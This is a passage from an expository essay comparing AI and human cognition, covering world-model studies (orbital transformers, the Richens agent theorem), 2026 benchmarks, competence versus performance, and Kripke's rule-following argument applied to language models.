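where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the masses of the planet and the sun, and *r* is the distance between them. The network's force predictions were poor. When a computer searched for a formula that described them, it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)), which doesn't even contain the distance. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time, so the force examples were sufficient for a learner that started from the right quantities.

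A network that passes this test has organised what it learned from prediction around quantities that also matter for other tasks. A network that fails can still carry over some of what it learned. In the same study, an Othello transformer trained to judge which player had more discs was right 95.6 per cent of the time if it had first learned to predict moves, and 75.4 per cent if it started from scratch. Another network, retrained to draw the board, often got squares wrong but still drew boards with exactly the right legal moves. It had apparently learned only as much about the board as its original task required. This is a form of shortcut learning, and it fits what Freeborn calls "fractured understanding", in which a network has real but piecemeal models, each reliable over a limited range.

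Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to choices in the network's design. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with nothing to indicate that symbol 3,000 lies next to symbol 3,001. In the new version, they used ordinary numbers and added some noise in training to make the network more robust. It developed a good internal record of the ellipse, Kepler's description of the orbit, when given the last 100 positions, and a nearly perfect record of the force (*R*² of about 0.999) when given only the last two.

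The second result is less surprising than it sounds. Over a short time step Δ*t*,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δ*t*²,

and acceleration is force divided by mass. A network that predicts well from two positions therefore has to compute something very close to the force. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's laws, and they checked the result with probes rather than by training the network on a new task. Their study still refutes the idea that transformers can't represent forces. It also shows that accurate prediction doesn't require them, since the ellipse-fitting network predicted paths better.

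### A proof about capable agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that a certain class of agents must have an internal world model. They use "world model" to mean the *transition probabilities*, which give the chance of each possible next state after each action in each state. Rodney Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model suggests that a good enough agent could manage without an internal one, but the proof rules this out for agents in that class.

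The proof shows how to extract the probabilities of an action's outcomes from an agent's choices. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door with some unknown probability, and we ask the robot to push the door 100 times. It can first switch on a red lamp, in which case it succeeds if the door opens at most 60 times, or a green lamp, in which case it succeeds if the door opens more than 60 times. A robot that is good at reaching goals will choose the option more likely to succeed. We then repeat the test with different limits. If the robot chooses green when the limit is 69 and red when it is 70, we can infer that the door opens on about 70 per cent of pushes.

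Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for some. Let *n* be the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ the largest share by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. If *P* is the true probability of some transition, the error in the extracted value is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For *P* = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 14 percentage points for goals of 11 steps, and about 4.5 points for goals of 101 steps. So an agent that succeeds at longer goals must contain a more accurate model. Richens and colleagues prove that there is no such guarantee for an agent that pursues only immediate results, since it can be perfect at one-step goals without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

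The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, where the agent can get from any state to any other and the rules never change. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. The most demanding assumption is that the agent never falls too far short on any of the goals. In a small experiment with 20 states and five actions, the researchers still recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals but did well on average.

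*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act at random or see only part of the world. But the goals must still concern the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, it may not need a model of the hidden world.

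The theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan. It treats the agent as a black box, so it would also apply to an enormous printed table listing the right action for every goal and history. That table would contain the information about the door only in the way a tide table contains information about the Moon. The extracted model may also leave out causes. If a barometer's needle and the weather change together, it may be impossible to tell from the transition probabilities which affects the other. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent needs this causal knowledge to adapt to a changed environment, though not to pursue new goals in the same one.

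To apply the theorem to a real system, someone has to show that the system reaches a wide enough range of goals. Failing at those goals doesn't prove that the system has no model, since it may have a good model but plan badly.

### What tests of newer systems add

GPT-4 and the small networks in these studies are far behind the systems of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The studies' main lesson, that a system can predict accurately even if its world model is incoherent, doesn't depend on those scores.

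Several 2026 tests still find weaknesses of this sort. *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models could keep a simulated world running by working out what each event in a story changes and which events can follow. Scores fell steadily as the researchers removed ready-made structure from the world, and every model was worst at checking causal relations. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey from June, describes language models as unreliable simulators of text games unless developers train them to simulate. It also cites a test that required reasoning several steps ahead about physical actions. Leading models scored near chance, while people were highly accurate.

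Other results, however, suggest that some artificial systems do have world models. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) finds that even quite small language models keep track of the people and things in a story better than people do. After the June survey, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. The games are small, but this success is close to what the Richens theorem requires.

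The clearest evidence for video dates from 2024, when Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video generators on simulated balls that moved and collided according to simple laws. The generators were almost perfect on speeds and sizes like those in training but failed outside that range, where they tended to imitate the nearest training example. The best video generators are now much larger, so this experiment shows one way such a system can fail, but not how often today's systems do.

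The newest tests try to measure how well a model represents a world separately from its final answers. If the taxi researchers had looked only at final answers, they would have concluded that their networks had an excellent map. *CivWorldBench* (2026) examines how well eleven language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, predict the effects of interventions, and whether better predictions lead to better decisions.

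### Would people pass?

People would do badly on some of these tests. In 1983 Ian Moar and Gordon Bower asked residents of Cambridge, England, to judge the angles at which familiar streets meet. Their answers leaned towards right angles, so the angles of a triangle formed by three streets added up to more than 180 degrees, which cannot happen on a flat map. In 2017 William Warren and colleagues had people explore a virtual maze with hidden "wormholes" that moved and turned them without their noticing. The participants learned to find their way, and took shortcuts that made sense only in an impossible space.

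People also break the rule behind the corner test, that different descriptions of the same situation should lead to the same answers. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues found that doctors were more likely to choose surgery when they read that 90 per cent of patients survive it than when they read that 10 per cent die.

Kepler would have failed the orbit test, and Newton published the answer only 78 years after Kepler published his first laws of planetary motion. Ordinary people also have trouble applying their knowledge of motion to new tasks. In 1980, Michael McCloskey and colleagues asked students to draw the path of a ball leaving a curved tube, and many drew it continuing to curve. Failing to infer forces from paths therefore doesn't distinguish machines from most people.

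*World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows how to take an agent that falls short on some goals and construct a slightly different world in which the same behaviour would be nearly as good as possible. Similarly, someone who remembers every corner in a city as a right angle still has a model of the city, though it is wrong in places, and would give excellent directions in a squarer one.

Human drivers have two advantages over the taxi networks. They can see the street, so they don't have to work out where they are from a list of past turns. They can also learn that a road is closed and avoid it the next day, whereas the networks' weights stayed fixed throughout the test. A fairer comparison would make the driver navigate without seeing the street, or give the network a camera and let it keep learning.

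## Deciding whether a difference is one of kind

The taxi networks couldn't see the street, but few people would call that a difference in kind from human drivers, because a camera might remove it. In 1871, Charles Darwin argued that the mental difference between people and the higher animals, however large, is one of degree and not of kind. In arguments about AI, "difference in kind" has at least four meanings, and the same experiment can support a difference in one sense and count against a difference in another.

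| What "different in kind" could mean | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One side can learn things that the other never could | A proof, or failure with unlimited examples | Success by both sides, however slow |
| The two sides behave alike but use different mechanisms | Different internal steps, or different patterns of errors | The same steps on both sides |
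| A gap remains however much data and computation we add | Scores that level off below the other side's | Scores that catch up |
| One side wholly lacks an ability | Failure even without unrelated obstacles | One clear success |

### Testing each meaning

It is hard to find anything that people could learn and machines never could, or the reverse. Mathematicians have proved that transformers with unlimited steps and exact arithmetic can carry out any computation that a computer can, and so can a person with unlimited paper and patience. A more interesting question is what each can learn with a realistic amount of practice. Linguists have designed "impossible languages" that break the patterns of all human ones, for example by always putting "not" fourth in the sentence. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that language models did equally well on scientific text in its normal order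 and backwards, but it also cites studies in which models learned natural languages more efficiently than unnatural ones. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) adds that models trained on ordinary English also learn to respond to strings that no English speaker would understand. If there is a difference in kind, it may be that machines can learn more than people.

To compare mechanisms, most researchers start from the three levels of description in the neuroscientist David Marr's book *Vision* (1982). The top level is what a system computes and why. A shop's till, for instance, adds up prices. The middle level is the steps it follows and how it represents the numbers, such as in decimal or binary. The bottom level is the physical parts, such as cogs or transistors. Brains and computer chips obviously differ at the bottom level, so the dispute is mostly about the middle one.

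Patterns of errors give some evidence about those steps. Suppose a person and a network each label 80 of 100 pictures correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, we would expect both to be right on 64 pictures and both wrong on 4, so their results would match on 68. If their results match on 84, which is halfway from 68 to 100, the score is 0.5. Standard image networks in 2020 scored only slightly above zero when compared with people, but matched one another closely. The networks were probably using different steps from people, though we can't tell from the score what those steps were.

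A lasting gap between networks and people is difficult to establish because nobody can add data for ever. Suppose a network's error rate is 32 per cent, then 18 per cent with ten times the data and 11 per cent with a hundred times. A curve that levels off at 4 per cent fits these results exactly, and one that keeps falling towards zero fits them to within one percentage point. After four more tenfold increases, the first curve predicts an error rate of 4.4 per cent and the second predicts 1 per cent. If people's error rate is 2 per cent, the network would never match them on the first curve but would overtake them on the second, and the three measurements aren't enough to tell which curve is right.

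The claim that an ability is wholly absent is the easiest to refute, since one clear success is enough. But a failure supports the claim only if nothing else caused it.

### Giving both sides a fair test

Linguists distinguish *competence*, what a speaker knows, from *performance*, what they do. Someone who says "I swimmed yesterday" by accident still knows the verb. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should apply the same distinction to machines, as psychologists already do with infants and animals.

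Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but the shape of their throats could explain that. Researchers therefore raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with a human family and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. His failure makes it much more likely that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

Several supposed differences between people and machines have shrunk after similar care:

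- **Senses.** Tiny changes to a photograph of a cat can make a network label it a dog, though people notice nothing. When Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues designed changes that still worked on networks behind a simulated human retina, people who saw the pictures briefly also tended to answer "dog".
- **Instructions.** Some networks label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". They have to pick from a fixed list, whereas people can say what they like. Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone gave people such a list, and they chose the network's label more often than chance would predict.
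- **Materials.** People's ability to recognise an object from a small patch of a picture collapses suddenly as the patch shrinks, while networks seemed to decline gradually. But the researchers had selected the patches using people. With patches selected using networks, the networks collapsed suddenly too.

A fair comparison also matches the practice that people and machines get. Firestone's main example of a difference that remains even in careful comparisons is how much practice each needs. On one problem that involved judging whether two shapes were the same, people needed about six examples, while the best convolutional network was still no better than chance after a million. Ducklings and honeybees can learn similar tasks. Firestone concluded that the difference was probably deep, though he allowed that another test might show otherwise.

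In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) first confirmed that networks trained from scratch on pairs of squiggles stayed at chance. They then trained a transformer, which had already learned from huge numbers of captioned pictures, on 6,400 pictures of squiggle pairs. It judged new squiggle pairs correctly 99.6 per cent of the time, and averaged 97.8 per cent on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects. A convolutional network with the same preparation averaged 83.9 per cent on those new kinds of image, so Firestone's result did not reflect a permanent limit of that design.

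The gap has not disappeared completely. One of the transformer's five training runs went much worse than the others. After training on photographs instead of squiggles, the transformer did no better than chance on squiggles, apparently because it had learned to compare colour or texture. People also still need far fewer examples. Training on a million more squiggles had not removed the original gap, but a different kind of training did, so anyone who calls a gap permanent has to say which kinds of training they mean.

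### Learning the same new material

Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, compared people and language models on the same invented facts, which ranked Einstein, Elvis Presley and three American presidents by skill at chess. Learners studied one pair at a time, in statements such as "Lincoln is better than Einstein", and marked each statement true or false. The two names in a pair always appeared in the same order. The test then asked about every pair in both orders. Some questions only reversed a studied fact, while others required combining several facts.

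Of the 72 people who took part, 54 learned the facts well enough for the researchers to analyse their test answers. Those 54 scored 90 per cent when the ranking put Einstein above Presley, and 86 per cent when it put Presley above Einstein. Three language models that learned the facts by *fine-tuning*, which changes a network's weights, scored 79 and 73 per cent. The models answered every studied question correctly but did no better than chance on the reversed ones.

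The models did better when the studied facts were in the prompt, though still not as well as people. Llama 3.1 was almost perfect when the prompt gave it the finished ranking instead, and did about as well as people when the prompt contained only the facts needed for each question. So Llama 3.1 could do the reasoning, but it didn't organise the facts in the most useful way by itself.

Of the 54 people, 37 reported relying on a ranking during the test, although nobody had instructed them to. They were faster and about ten percentage points more accurate than the rest, who mostly recalled separate facts. People therefore differ from one another in the steps they use, which is Marr's middle level, so a difference in steps isn't enough to separate people from machines.

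The comparison was close but not exact. People could think for as long as they liked before answering, while the fine-tuned models learned to reply with just "true" or "false". In-context learning differs in another way, because the model can see the study material while it answers, and people weren't allowed notes. A useful follow-up would be to let a model write its own ranking during study, then fine-tune it on what it wrote. If that closed the gap, the difference would have come from a missing study habit, which developers could supply.

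*Comparing supervised learning dynamics* (Huber, Mast and Wichmann, 2024) compares people and neural networks given the same practice at classifying unfamiliar objects. The researchers generated three families of objects by simulating growth and evolution from a 20-sided solid. Twelve people saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and chose one of three names. In each of six rounds, they practised on the same 36 pictures with feedback, then took a test on 51 new ones without feedback. Six networks that had already learned to classify ImageNet pictures went through the same rounds.

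The networks needed about as few pictures as people did, contrary to the common belief that machines always need far more data. But their accuracy rose first on the practised pictures and later on new ones, a delay that Huber and colleagues call a *generalisation lag*. People's accuracy on both rose together from the start.

That name can suggest more than the experiment showed. *Contrasting learning dynamics* (2024), a shorter account of the experiment, reports that the networks' test scores, taken alone, matched the human ones well. So the networks weren't much slower than people to learn about new pictures, but they were quicker to learn the training pictures, perhaps because they are better at memorising. People and networks clearly learned differently, but the result doesn't show that networks lack an ability that people have.

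Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), people and models chose what to practise. GPT-5 did better than people while learning, but its scores dropped sharply in the test, and most models scored below people. People also generalised poorly, averaging only 0.15 on questions unlike the ones they had practised, compared with 0.64 on familiar types. Most models scored below 0.15 on the unfamiliar questions.

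### Can behaviour show that anyone follows a rule?

All these experiments infer what a learner has grasped from a limited number of answers. In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke, interpreting Ludwig Wittgenstein, argued that no number of answers could settle this. Imagine someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. They now work out 68 + 57 and get 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they have always meant *quus*, where

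*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

By that rule, the answer is 5. Everything the person has ever calculated fits both rules. This resembles Goodman's puzzle of "grue", but Goodman asked which predictions our evidence supports, while Kripke asks what makes it true that a person meant one rule and not the other.

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies the argument to language models. A model learns what "plus" means from a finite record of how people use it, so good scores on a finite test don't show that it has the rule for addition. The paper proposes testing whether a model can turn an example into a general formula, and whether it can apply a rule repeatedly to its own results.

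Researchers gave ten models pairs of word problems with the same structure but different numbers. Each model had to write a formula for one problem and use it to solve the other. One of the models, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, wrote 191 correct formulas and got the right answer with 181 of them. When the researchers greatly extended the range of the numbers, it got only 90 right. It had the correct formula but failed at the arithmetic, which looks more like a problem of performance than of competence.

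In another test, the models had to add long numbers one digit at a time by a stated procedure. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90 per cent for 5-digit numbers to 39 per cent for 35-digit numbers, which is close to what occasional slips would produce in a model that had the rule. If each digit carries the same small risk of a mistake, a 35-digit sum is like seven 5-digit sums in a row, and the expected accuracy is 0.9<sup>7</sup>, or about 48 per cent. Llama 3.1's accuracy fell from 82 per cent to zero, where the same calculation predicts 25 per cent, so a constant risk of mistakes per digit can't explain its failure.

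A correct answer didn't always mean that the model had used the rule. Only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums came with the correct steps, so it seems to have had another way to add.

Kripke's argument was originally about people, and it still applies to them. Nobody has added more than a finite number of pairs of numbers. A person's dispositions don't settle whether they mean addition, because people are disposed to make mistakes in long sums and would die before finishing some of them. We call some answers mistakes because we assume that the person means addition. The distinction between competence and performance depends on the same assumption, since we have to decide what someone knows before we can say which answers misrepresent it.

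Kripke's own answer is that a person follows a rule as a member of a community that checks and corrects its members. Barman and colleagues think this separates people from models, because a speaker takes part in a continuing practice, whereas a model in a test faces a fixed set of questions. But the fixed set of questions is a feature of the test, and a person sitting a written exam faces one too. Outside such tests, developers correct models during training, and users correct them in conversation.

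Finite behaviour can't prove that a person follows a rule, if proof means ruling out every variant like quus, but it can make some variants much less plausible. We can test the learner on sums far longer than any it has practised, see whether its errors look like slips, and check whether it can find and correct them. These tests are reasonable for both people and models, provided we accept the same evidence from each.

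### Where the main positions stand

The psychologist Alison Gopnik is among the best-known defenders of a difference in kind. She regards language models as a *cultural technology*, like writing or libraries, that passes on what people have already found out, whereas children also find things out for themselves. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) describes how Gopnik's group gave four-year-olds and AI models on-screen machines that lit up only for certain combinations of blocks. The children readily figured out how the machines worked, but the models of the time struggled.

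In an article from the Templeton Foundation, Gopnik also objects to the popular picture of current AI systems as a golem, a clay figure that comes to life and escapes its maker. She compares them instead to the folk tale of stone soup, in which travellers promise villagers a soup made only from stones, then ask for carrots, onions and meat to improve it. Similarly, companies credit their algorithms with an intelligence that comes largely from people's writing and feedback. She returns to both stories in The Humanist Review's *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026).

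The stone soup story is about where an ability comes from, so new test scores don't refute it. But adults also get most of what they know from other people, and no child reinvents algebra alone. The claim that models can't discover how an unfamiliar machine works is harder to defend now that GPT-6 Astra has learned the rules of ARC-AGI-3's games by trying moves. Even the older evidence often showed a difference of degree. In 2023 Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik asked children aged three to seven and GPT-4 which object could solve a problem in an unusual way, such as using a round-bottomed teapot to draw a circle. The children chose well about 85 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 about 76 per cent.

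Melanie Mitchell's argument is more about how AI systems work. In *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), she argues that a person's skill at one task often predicts their skill at similar ones, whereas AI systems can excel at one problem and fail at another much like it. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she describes AI as an "alien intelligence" that works in non-human ways, and recommends studying it with the methods psychologists use for babies and animals.

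Mitchell's own experiments give examples. Her post *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" People did about as well with a shuffled alphabet as with the usual one, but GPT models did substantially worse. Her group also gave people and three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, a simpler version of the ARC grid puzzles and asked them to state the rule. When their grids were correct, people gave the intended rule about 90 per cent of the time and the models about 70 per cent.

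This is good evidence that a model can reach the right answer by an odd method. But some of the models' unintended rules did fit all the examples, so they were legitimate generalisations that people wouldn't have chosen. People have uneven abilities too. For example, some can catch a pendulum's weight in a bucket but can't draw its path. Researchers could measure whether models are more uneven than people by giving many of each the same set of related tasks and comparing how well scores on one task predict scores on another in each group.

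Ilievski and colleagues treat human and machine generalisation as complementary. In their view, people tend to form sparse concepts that they can combine and apply to new settings by analogy, while statistical AI forms patterns and probability distributions. They consider people good at learning from few examples and machines good at handling enormous and complicated data. Both overgeneralise, models by inventing facts and people by stereotyping one another.

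If people and machines had complementary strengths, a team of both should often beat either alone. Ilievski and colleagues acknowledge that in many domains such teams have so far done worse than the best person or the best model. That could be because people don't know when to trust the machine, which wouldn't count against the theory. They also say that only the results of human and machine generalisation need to fit together, so their practical advice doesn't depend on whether the mechanisms differ in kind.

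People who think the difference is one of degree can point to gaps that have closed, such as in judging whether two shapes are the same, and to cases in which models learn much as people do. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports that a language model tuned on people's answers matched their learning curves better than the best Bayesian models, which had logical rules built in. But a model tuned on correct answers learned the task better and resembled people much less. So researchers can train a network to imitate human learning even if it doesn't learn that way by default. The claim that every remaining gap will close with enough data is also hard to test unless somebody says how much is enough.

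The last position is that the question is badly posed. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, warns against *anthropofabulation*, which means judging machines against an inflated idea of human ability. Even careful studies can do this to some degree. Han and McClelland excluded 18 of their 72 participants for not learning the facts well enough, and Huber and colleagues excluded 5 of 12, mostly because they showed no sign of learning. These exclusions were reasonable, because it makes little sense to test whether people can generalise something they never learned. But they meant that the networks were compared only with the people who had succeeded in learning.

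"Machine" is just as vague, covering both a 2012 image classifier and a team of agents with a proof checker. On this view, "are machines different in kind?" has no answer until somebody specifies the system, the ability and the meaning of "kind". That objection is much weaker against narrower questions. For example, we know quite well what it would mean for a network to learn language from only as many words as a child hears, though nobody yet knows how to build one that does this as well as a child.
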